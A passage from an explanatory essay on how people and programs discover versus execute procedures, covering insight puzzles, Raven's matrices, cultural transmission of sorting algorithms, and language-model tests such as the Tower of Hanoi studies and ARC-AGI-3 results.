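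A computer can also solve the puzzle with a general method that Jack Edmonds published in 1965 for pairing up the points of a network. The method is fast and needs neither colors nor parity. But someone still has to see that the squares can be treated as points and a domino as a link between two of them.

### Bread and butter

Kaplan and Simon wanted to know how people find the productive representation. They gave each group one of four versions of the mutilated board. One was blank, and another had squares in two alternating colors. The third had the words "black" and "pink" printed on alternate squares, and the fourth had "bread" and "butter". The researchers gave hints to people who got stuck.

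The people with the blank board found the puzzle hardest. Those with the bread-and-butter board found it easiest, taking about half as long and needing about one hint on average, compared with about three for the blank board. The other two groups came in between.

All three marked boards show the same alternating pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't explain why bread and butter worked best. People expect a checkerboard to have colors and may therefore ignore them, but the words "bread" and "butter" are odd enough there that people look for a reason. The two words also go together, like the two halves of a domino.

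Prior knowledge can have a similar effect. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts solved the puzzle better than other people but had less of an "Aha!" experience when they did. They are used to thinking about the colors of squares, so they probably started closer to the solution.

Kaplan and Simon also analyzed what people said while they worked. The most useful heuristic was to notice what stayed the same from one failed attempt to the next. In this puzzle, the two squares left over after placing 30 dominoes are always the same color. A solver who notices this and asks why is close to the proof. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a way to represent the problem as well as for a solution within a given representation, and that the same kinds of process explain both searches.

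A good representation can help with other problems too. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, describe a cube of cheese made of 27 small cubes, three along each edge. A worm starts at a corner and eats its way from each small cube to a neighboring one, trying to eat all 27 and finish with the one in the middle. If we color the small cubes alternately, 14 have one color (the eight corners and six face centers) and 13 have the other (the 12 cubes at the midpoints of the edges and the one in the middle). The worm's path alternates between colors, so a path through all 27 cubes must begin and end with the more common color. The middle cube has the less common one, so the worm can't finish there, wherever it starts.

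Someone who already knows the checkerboard proof can solve this problem almost by routine, if they think to use it. But Chronicle and colleagues note that Kaplan and Simon's account may not generalize, because it isn't clear which constant features would help people solve other insight problems.

### Changing the representation

Many psychologists think that a change of representation distinguishes insight from ordinary problem solving. *Search and Coherence-Building in Intuition and Insight Problem Solving* gives an example from Max Wertheimer, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology. A square and a parallelogram overlap, and the task is to find the sum of their areas from two lengths, a and b. The problem looks complicated until one regroups the lines as two right-angled triangles, which fit together to make a rectangle with area a × b.

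According to the theory of representational change, people get stuck because their knowledge leads them to describe a problem wrongly, and insight comes when they drop an assumption they didn't know they were making. For example, one puzzle asks the solver to correct the false matchstick equation III = III + III by moving only one stick. The solution is to lay the upright stick of the plus sign flat, which gives III = III = III, but most people assume that an equation has just one equals sign. In *An eye movement study of insight problem solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and Raney recorded where 24 people looked while they solved such puzzles, and found the patterns that the theory predicts.

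*Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes this theory as an extension of Newell and Simon's, since a representation determines which space people search. In the card games, reported in 2023, players had to discover a hidden sorting rule. The less the rule had to do with the rules players already knew, the harder it was to find.

An experiment with 168 people suggests that both search and a change of representation matter. In a puzzle by the psychologist George Katona, 16 sticks form five squares, and the solver has to make four squares by moving three sticks. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports that a hint that narrowed the search and a hint that helped people change their representation each had little effect alone, but people who received both did much better. So people may still have a lot of searching to do once they have the right representation.

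In a 2025 study by Maxi Becker, Tobias Sommer and Roberto Cabeza, people solved visual puzzles in a brain scanner. Patterns of activity in the visual cortex changed more when a solution came with a feeling of insight, and larger changes were associated with better memory of the solution later. This also supports the idea that the brain reorganizes its representation of the puzzle at such moments, but it doesn't show how the brain finds the new representation.

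The suddenness of insight isn't good evidence against search. A search can go on without our being aware of it, and a computer that tries keys one by one still opens the lock all at once. Ormerod and Ross warn against inferring the process from the feeling, and want researchers to study the two separately. Evidence about the process is still thin. In 2012, after more than 25 years of teaching a course on problem solving, Batchelder and Alexander concluded that psychologists knew very little about it and had no good formal theory.

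### Whether the objection moves up a level

Kaplan and Simon's account partly answers Chalmers and his colleagues. It explains how a solver could get from a bad representation to a good one without being given it, because the failed attempts provide the clue. But the solver has to describe the two squares left uncovered after each failed attempt by their color. Someone who recorded only how far they were from the edge would see nothing constant. So a search for representations needs a list of features to look at, and if another search found that list, that search needed a list too.

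The regress of questions has to end, because every mind and every program starts with some language for describing things. People get theirs from evolution and education, and programs get theirs from programmers or training. As in Levin's search, the idea of counting colors comes sooner if the language can express it briefly. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon saw no sharp boundary between tidy puzzles and messy real problems, and no reason to think that AI would need unknown concepts to handle the messy ones. The regress is no reason to disagree, since a search that starts from a fixed language is still a search.

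The objection also applies to a general language for describing problems, but with less force. BACON's programmers chose a representation for one law that they already knew. A general language would have to work for many problems, including some its designers had never seen, so they could not tailor it to all of them. This suggests a test, never applied to BACON, of whether a program has discovered something. Researchers should fix the program's language and training before anyone chooses the problem, and then see whether it finds a representation that makes the problem easy.

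## How people find procedures and learn them from one another

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test, asks people to find regularities in patterns they have never seen, using whatever language and training they already have. The test uses shapes instead of words, so it depends little on reading ability, the factor that complicated Patel's literacy objection to Deutsch.

### What the best solvers do differently

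Each problem in the test is a three-by-three grid with the bottom right box empty. The test-taker chooses what belongs there from eight alternatives. In an easy problem, every row might contain a diamond, a triangle and a square, with one dark, one striped and one clear line. If the bottom row has the diamond, the triangle, and the striped and clear lines, the answer is a square with a dark line. Harder problems combine more rules or make it difficult to see which figures belong together.

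Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, tried to find out what the best solvers do differently. They tracked the eye movements of 12 university students who talked aloud while working on 34 problems, and asked 22 others to explain their answers afterwards. All the students worked in small steps, comparing two boxes at a time and usually finding one rule before looking for the next. But the students in the first group each made between 2 and 20 errors. On average, that group missed 16 percent of the problems with one rule and 59 percent of those with three or four.

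The researchers then wrote a program called FAIRAVEN that worked in the same small steps. It consisted of 121 if-then instructions and solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same number as the median student. It failed when a figure had no counterpart elsewhere in its row. It also could not back up after matching the wrong figures, and it could not keep track when evidence for several rules emerged at once.

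An improved version, BETTERAVEN, solved 32 problems, as many as the best student. The researchers had added 15 instructions, called a goal monitor, that divide a problem into subgoals, record progress, and back up when a guess fails. They made the program look for one rule at a time and let it match a figure with nothing. They also gave it another kind of rule, in which two boxes in a row share a feature that the third lacks. They disabled parts of the program to see which changes mattered.

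| Program | Problems solved (of 34) |
|---|---|
| FAIRAVEN | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN | 32 |
| BETTERAVEN without the extra kind of rule | 23 |
| BETTERAVEN with room for five rules | 28 |
| BETTERAVEN with room for four rules | 24 |
| BETTERAVEN with room for three rules | 21 |

In the last three versions, any further rules pushed goals out of the program's memory. Memory clearly matters, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best students could manage more goals at once. But they turned the median solver, FAIRAVEN, into the best one, BETTERAVEN, by adding instructions. A faster computer would not have helped FAIRAVEN, and BETTERAVEN did better partly because it did fewer things at the same time.

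The programmers gave both programs a list of rules and a description of every figure in words, so the programs only had to recognize which rules applied, not discover new kinds of rule. BACON's programmers had similarly supplied the right columns of numbers. The researchers concede that BETTERAVEN falls far short of the human ability to infer new rules, but they point out that nearly all the students already knew most of the rules on the list.

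The students' explanations give better evidence about discovery. Suppose three arrows in a row point to twelve, four and eight o'clock. A student can describe them as three directions that each occur once, or as one arrow that turns 120 degrees at each step. On problems that allowed both kinds of description, students who described a change from box to box were wrong 31 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those who only listed the values. The highest scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed values, while the lowest scorers did each about equally often. A good representation seems to help, as it did with the mutilated checkerboard, but people who are better at the test for other reasons may also prefer to describe changes.

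Carpenter and colleagues also used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to test how well people execute a procedure they already know. The player has to move a pyramid of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers taught 45 students to free the largest disk by first moving the smaller pyramid on top of it out of the way, to move that pyramid by freeing its largest disk in the same way, and so on. Seven disks take 2^7 − 1 = 127 moves, and the player has to keep many unfinished goals in mind.

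The students' errors on this puzzle had a correlation of 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test, nearly as high as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. So a test meant to measure how well people find rules ranks them in much the same order as one that measures how accurately they follow instructions. Carpenter and colleagues note that the taught method still requires some abstraction, because the player must recognize each new arrangement of disks as a case of the same problem.

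### Memory, speed and reasoning

People who think that minds differ only in speed and memory can point to much similar evidence. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in the *Technical Supplement for the article "A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences"*, combined 46 studies of about 51,000 people. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated at 0.72 with short-term memory and 0.53 with processing speed. These figures are corrected for measurement error, which makes them higher than the correlations between raw test scores.

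The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that the other predicts, which is 52 percent for memory and 28 percent for speed. We can't simply add these, because memory and speed also have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. Together they predict

(0.72² + 0.53² − 2 × 0.72 × 0.53 × 0.49) / (1 − 0.49²) = 0.56,

or 56 percent of the variation in reasoning. That leaves 44 percent for everything else.

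But acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, correlated slightly more strongly with reasoning than memory did, at 0.77. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and Bryan and Mayer put the average correlation between abilities at 0.52 to 0.66, depending on the method. The figures for memory and speed also come from statistical models that connect all the abilities through a single general factor, so we can't conclude from them that memory by itself makes people reason well.

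Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, predicts intelligence better than simple storage does. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023) reports that repeating digits backward is almost twice as strongly related to intelligence as repeating them forward. In *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, Chuderski (2022) reports that working memory accounts for half to three-quarters of the variation in fluid intelligence, more than any other basic process. Speed makes a moderate contribution, which disappears once researchers account for other factors.

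But how much working memory matters depends on how much time people have. In one experiment that Chuderski describes, working memory shared all of its variation with intelligence scores under a strict time limit, but only 36 percent with virtually no limit. The lower figure is probably the better guide to discoveries like Karatsuba's, which took him days.

Chuderski also argues that finding rules contributes little to what these tests measure. In three experiments, researchers taught people the rules of Raven's test before they took it. If discovering the rules were an important part of the test, teaching them should have changed what the scores measure. But the scores' correlation with working memory rose in two experiments and stayed about the same in the third. Chuderski concludes that the tests mostly measure how well people can represent relations between things.

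If Carpenter and colleagues are right that hard problems overload people's memory, one might expect memory to matter more on problems with more rules. Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2025), in *Past reflections, present insights*, tested this with 543 people and, like most earlier studies, found no support for it. However, *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test the causality of working memory capacity for fluid intelligence* argues that this kind of comparison can't show whether memory capacity affects intelligence. One difficulty is that a problem almost everyone fails can't correlate strongly with anything.

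The evidence only modestly supports the speed-and-memory view. People with better working memory solve more short puzzles, particularly when they have to hurry. But if Chuderski is right, the puzzles barely measure discovery, so even a perfect correlation between scores and memory would not show that discovery depends on memory alone. Scores also depend on which procedures people know. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study in which sixth graders did better on the easier part of Raven's test after learning the general strategy that both programs use, though nothing had been done to increase their memory capacity.

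### Sorting pictures for twelve generations

Raven's test also leaves out learning from other people, which is how people usually acquire procedures. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, studied how procedures spread through groups. Each participant saw six pictures in a row and had to put them into a hidden order. They could compare any two pictures, which swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Fewer comparisons earned a higher reward.

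The researchers organized 3,450 people into 20 populations with 12 generations of 15 people each. The populations formed ten pairs, and the two in each pair shared a first generation, whose members worked alone. Everyone in later generations saw eight people from the generation before and chose up to three to learn from. In one population of each pair they could see those people's scores, and in the other they couldn't. All participants then left a demonstration and a written description for the next generation.

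Most people who used a recognizable algorithm used either selection sort or gnome sort. In selection sort, the player compares the first picture with each of the others in turn, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. This always works and takes 15 comparisons every time. Gnome sort is usually faster but harder to describe. The player compares neighbors from left to right, and whenever two pictures change places, follows the one that moved left until it stops moving, then returns to where they left off.

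Suppose the pictures start in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 6. A player using gnome sort compares 2 with 1 and swaps them, then compares 2 with 3 and 3 with 5 and leaves both pairs in place. Next, the player compares 5 with 4 and swaps them, checks 4 against 3 and leaves them in place, then returns to compare 5 with 6. That makes six comparisons instead of 15. If all starting orders are equally likely, gnome sort takes about 11 comparisons on average.

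Of the 150 people who worked alone, 26 used selection sort, 20 used gnome sort, and more than half used no recognizable algorithm. Whether each of the two algorithms then spread or died out depended on how people chose their teachers. Selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations in which scores were hidden, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten in which scores were visible. By the last two generations, more than half the participants in the visible-score populations used gnome sort.

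Choosing teachers mattered because gnome sort was hard to pass on. Of the people who learned from a high scorer, 65 percent did not become high scorers. On average, two people in each first generation used gnome sort. If two of 15 people know a method, a sample of eight will include at least one of them 80 percent of the time, and visible scores help a learner pick that person out. A learner who chooses three of the eight without seeing their scores will pick someone who knows it only 37 percent of the time. The hidden-score populations therefore had far fewer chances to copy gnome sort.

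People working alone scored an average of 0.33 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum. In the last four generations, populations averaged 0.43 when scores were hidden and 0.51 when they were visible. Someone who followed selection sort, the easier method, without a mistake would have scored 0.55, which is higher than any of these averages.

In a follow-up experiment, people worked alone through 52 rounds, the same number as four generations combined. They did better than the populations with hidden scores but worse than those with visible scores. So copying others helped more than practicing alone only when people could tell whom to copy.

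The experiment is stronger evidence about how people keep procedures than about how they find them. About two in every 15 people in the first generation found gnome sort while working alone, so a single person could discover it. The game also gave everyone an exact score, whereas outside the laboratory it is often hard to tell whose way of farming or teaching works best, and people may copy someone who was merely lucky.

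### Cultural search

The results nevertheless fit a third position in the dispute about minds, that discovery is mainly the work of populations. Turing took this view in his 1948 report, where he described a "cultural search" for new techniques, carried out by the human community as a whole, as one form of the search he thought intelligence requires. He reasoned that a person in isolation does not develop any intellectual power, and that people spend their first 20 years or so absorbing the techniques of others before they may make a very few discoveries of their own and pass them on.

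The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson modeled a similar idea mathematically in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Their models predicted that rare inventions can survive if people choose to learn from the successful, as happened in the sorting game. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who has worked with both, argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its dominance more to accumulated culture than to individual cleverness. Gelpi and Buchsbaum likewise write in *Children as cultural explorers* (2022) that societies have built up adaptations too complex for anyone to develop within a single generation.

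One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that can destroy vitamin B1 in the body unless it is properly prepared. The local Yandruwandha people prepared it safely, but the explorers, who had seen them use the plant, copied only part of the procedure. They could easily have carried out the whole procedure, but to discover it themselves they would have had to connect a slowly developing illness with the way they made their flour.

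Bill Thompson, who led the sorting study, said in an interview with the AI company Imbue (2023) that to understand how people come to have complex algorithms, such as those for solving a Rubik's cube, we need a way to reason about how knowledge accumulates across people. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022) offer one way to do this in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*. They show that a series of generations can accumulate information through a form of Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in light of evidence), with the work spread over many people.

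A population can find a solution that no member could find alone if the solution comes in parts and people can recognize each part as an improvement. The 100-bit program discussed earlier took longer than the age of the universe to find in one piece, but only about two months in five parts. Five generations could find one part each, and nobody would need to find more than 20 bits. But if the first four parts are useless without the fifth, no one has a reason to pass them on.

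### What one better finder adds

In 2004 Henrich published a model that helps to show how much an exceptional person matters. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The typical copy is worse by an amount a, but copies vary, and a few people surpass their teacher through luck or insight. If b measures how much the copies vary, and N people are learning, average skill changes in each generation by

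b × (ln N + 0.577) − a,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take b = 1 and a = 7. A group of 100 loses 1.8 units of skill in a generation, a group of 10,000 gains 2.8, and a group of about 600 breaks even. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania seem to have lost skills such as making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Other archaeologists dispute this explanation.

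If one person's typical result is better than everyone else's in the group by an amount A, Henrich's assumptions imply that this person does as much for the group's best skill as e^(A/b) ordinary learners. With b = 1, an advantage of 3 is equivalent to 20 ordinary learners, and an advantage of 7 to about 1,100. One person with an advantage of 7 in every generation would make a group of 100 improve instead of decline, but would make almost no difference in a group of a million. The exact numbers depend on Henrich's assumption about how copies vary, but a better finder generally matters most when few others are looking.

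The comparison with mechanical search gives a similar answer. If people search separately, doubling their number makes up for one bit of advantage. If everyone now alive, about 2^33 people, worked on the same problem, they could make up for about 33 bits. They could not make up for 200 bits unless they could divide the problem into parts.

Some historical evidence suggests that individual discoverers are replaceable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and argued that inventions become inevitable once a culture is ready for them. On this view, a more skilled discoverer mostly makes a discovery happen sooner.

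Usually only two or three people make the same discovery independently, while thousands of others with the same books do not. The sociologist Robert Merton counted at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that others also made. It took 30 other scientists, several of them as famous as Kelvin, to make those same discoveries. Merton concluded that a genius does the work of a considerable number of other scientists, so Kelvin was replaceable, but only by many people together.

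The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a harder case for the population view. He learned much of his mathematics from a book that listed thousands of results with little proof, and he filled notebooks with his own results before working with any leading mathematician. Many were already known in Europe, but others were new and surprised European experts. He depended on culture for the book, but many other students had read it too, and their numbers did not make up for whatever he did differently.

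Larger populations may not help if everyone in them tends to miss the same things. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, argue that cognitive biases limit how far people can build on one another's inventions. Millions of people had multiplied by the school method before Karatsuba found a faster one, and they all passed it on unchanged. One person with different biases could then contribute more than any number of additional people who think alike.

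## Tests that separate execution from discovery in language models

Raven's test requires people to find the rules and then apply them, so the score mixes discovery with execution. Researchers can separate the two more cleanly in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can give a model a complete procedure and count how many steps it gets right, or hide the rules of a game and see whether the model works them out. They can also retest the same model with a better memory or different tools, which is rarely possible with a person.

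### The Tower of Hanoi with instructions

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which Carpenter and colleagues had given to students. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other color. In river crossing, several actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the fourth puzzle, the model must turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another in the fewest moves.

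A simulator checked every move, and each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and dropped to almost zero past a certain size that varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi nearly every time with five disks (31 moves) but almost never with eight (255 moves). Near the size where accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less intermediate work, though they were mostly well below their output limits.

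The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, so that the model only had to carry out the steps. This hardly helped, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They found the result surprising because devising a solution should take much more computation than following one.

But the models were probably reproducing a learned algorithm rather than devising one. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so its algorithm must have appeared many times in their training data. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. If they already had the plan, supplying it added nothing, and both versions of the experiment measured execution.

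The river crossing results are better evidence about discovery. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but in river crossing it went wrong after about four. It neither recalled nor found a solution even with three actors and three agents, a version that takes only 11 moves. Six people and a boat can be distributed over two riverbanks in 2^7 = 128 ways, so a patient person could find the solution by exhaustive search. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, but that can't be the whole explanation, since puzzles about three couples and a boat have been in print for centuries.

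### Which objections hold

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared the same month. Its human author thanks the AI model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections.

The first is that some solutions were too long to write down. The researchers allowed up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 and the one for 13 disks about 82,000. Failures on the largest puzzles are therefore uninformative. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and checker jumping with 20 checkers on each side takes 440 moves. Even allowing for intermediate work, the limit doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed so early.

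The reply also suggests that models have some awareness of their limits, so a model might stop on purpose instead of writing out thousands of moves. This could explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, but not why they made wrong moves early in the list. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50.

The second objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. The boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs. The researchers counted these cases as failures. The objection is correct, but it doesn't apply to the failures with three pairs.

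Third, the reply reports that models did very well when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. This is good evidence that the models had the procedure and that the collapse was a failure of execution. It isn't evidence that they can discover a procedure, because the program is in many textbooks.

The reply concludes that the real question is whether researchers can tell "reasoning from typing", but the typing matters in this dispute because the claim that a person can carry out any computation is a claim about execution. Someone who knows the algorithm but makes a mistake at the hundredth move hasn't executed it.

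### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no discovery. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of several common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. Suppose "river" is 41, "chair" is −17 and "bread" is 8. If the words are river, chair, bread and river, the correct totals are 41, 24, 32 and 73. Because the model is given all the knowledge and the plan it needs, any mistake is a mistake in execution.

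The experiment tested seven models from two families, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best had a more than 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, although the smaller ones could already do a single step.

The model's accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced its earlier answers with their own and controlled how many of the totals were wrong. When all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, presumably because the text had become so long. The model made more mistakes as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text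 full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier answers was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. Deleting the earlier turns worked much better, as did using reasoning models, whose accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their intermediate work, the reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

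Intermediate work also let models do long calculations in a single turn. The researchers measured the most words a model could add up at once with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without intermediate work, even a model with a trillion parameters could not add up more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

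### Why small gains in accuracy matter

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. The probability of getting t steps right in a row is then p^t. The number of steps H that it can complete with probability s satisfies p^H = s, so

H = ln s / ln p.

With s = 0.5, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time can do about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent it can do about 693, and at 99.99 percent about 6,931. Improving from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it lets the model do about ten times as many steps in a run.

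The formula also shows how a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. The table gives the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |

A model in the first column is equally reliable at every move, yet it would solve small puzzles and then seem to abruptly lose the ability to reason on larger ones. A sharp drop in accuracy is therefore not in itself evidence of a limit on reasoning. But constant reliability can't fully explain the results of Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

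We can also use the formula to calculate accuracy per step from the number of steps a model can do. If GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with 80 percent accuracy, it made about one mistake in 9,800 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about one in 540. Their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, yet GPT-5 could do about 18 times as many steps.

Doubling the length of a run requires halving the error rate, so each doubling requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length, and so does raising it from 99.5 to 99.75. Sinha and colleagues use this to explain how the length of tasks AI can do could keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests barely rose.

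### Inferring a rule

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver isn't given the procedure. Each puzzle in ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of colored input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then draw the output for a new input. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and turn it blue. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help much.

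In an early experiment on problems of this kind, language models were in a sense better at discovering rules than at applying them. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models propose rules, select the best ones and refine them. The models did this very well on most sets of problems, as long as a separate program applied the rules. But they struggled to apply their own rules, and small changes to the problems could cause them to make mistakes.

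ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids of earlier versions with simple video games. The player sees a screen of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. This follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, since a player that tries things at random will use too many actions. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

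Scores changed little for a few months. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Claude Opus 5 took the lead in late July with 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The autumn scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

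| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard software | ARC-AGI-3, developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | — | 0.43% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | — | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

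Small systems also improved on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's annual competition, where entries must run offline, the 2025 winner scored 24 percent at a cost of about 20 cents per puzzle. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize with a score of 91.25 percent.

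### Memory and the games

The last two columns of the table differ only in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long. Constantin (2026) concludes that Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model.

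The harness contains no information about the games and only preserves what the model has already worked out, so that conclusion goes too far. The result still supports the view that memory matters to discovery, because the same model went from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with a better memory and the same parameters.

Memory doesn't explain all the differences between models, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its scores in July when the company gave it the same two features. The higher of that model's two official scores was 13.3 percent, on the public games. Tripling that gives about 40 percent, far short of what Astra later achieved with similar help.

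Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human standard was the median number of actions among those who finished a level. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra beat this standard on 96 percent of levels and took about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

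People are still much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, enough to pay human players for more than 1,000 attempts at a game. More reasoning didn't always raise the cost, though. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at its highest reasoning effort, and 35.2 percent for nearly $50,000 with reasoning turned off.

### Rules written as programs

Newer work suggests that the weakness Qiu and colleagues found has shrunk but not disappeared. ARC Prize observed that once the best models understand how a game works, they generally carry out their plans about as efficiently as people. While playing, the model Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules and its next moves in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own. This is a change of representation, like coloring the mutilated checkerboard.

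Models do better when a program executes the rules for them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4 percent this way, up from 13.3 percent on the same games with the official harness. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the researchers reran the weakest games with more reasoning and kept the better score. The harness also helped with discovery, since that includes testing hypotheses. Still, the unaltered model was evidently capable of finding the rules of almost every game.

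It is harder to tell whether the models find rules or recognize them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored lower than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, although his test can't show what data the developers used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning.

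Chollet's measure of prior knowledge is meant to settle cases like this, but nobody can calculate it for a model trained on much of the internet. The scores therefore show that models can quickly find the rules of games they have never seen, but not how much of each rule they already knew from training. The games also have fixed rules that a human designed and ordinary players can find. Faisal writes that ARC Prize wants its next test, due in early 2027, to require genuinely new ideas.

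### What a network can express and what it learns

Some people argue that language models have no limits in principle because researchers have proved them Turing-complete. Nearly all these models are transformers, a type of neural network whose behavior depends on parameters called weights. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković proved that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if it has suitable weights, calculates with unlimited precision and can write out any number of intermediate steps.

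The theorem means that for every program, some setting of the weights makes the network compute it. Training is a search for that setting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will succeed. In 2022, for example, David Chiang and Peter Cholak set a transformer's weights by hand so that it could tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. Transformers that learn this task from examples usually fail on strings longer than those they were trained on.

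The running sum may be another example. Sinha and colleagues note that a model could in theory do all the additions in parallel in a single turn, so a large transformer with the right weights might add dozens of numbers without writing anything down. But none of the models they tested could add more than six numbers this way, so training hadn't produced such weights.

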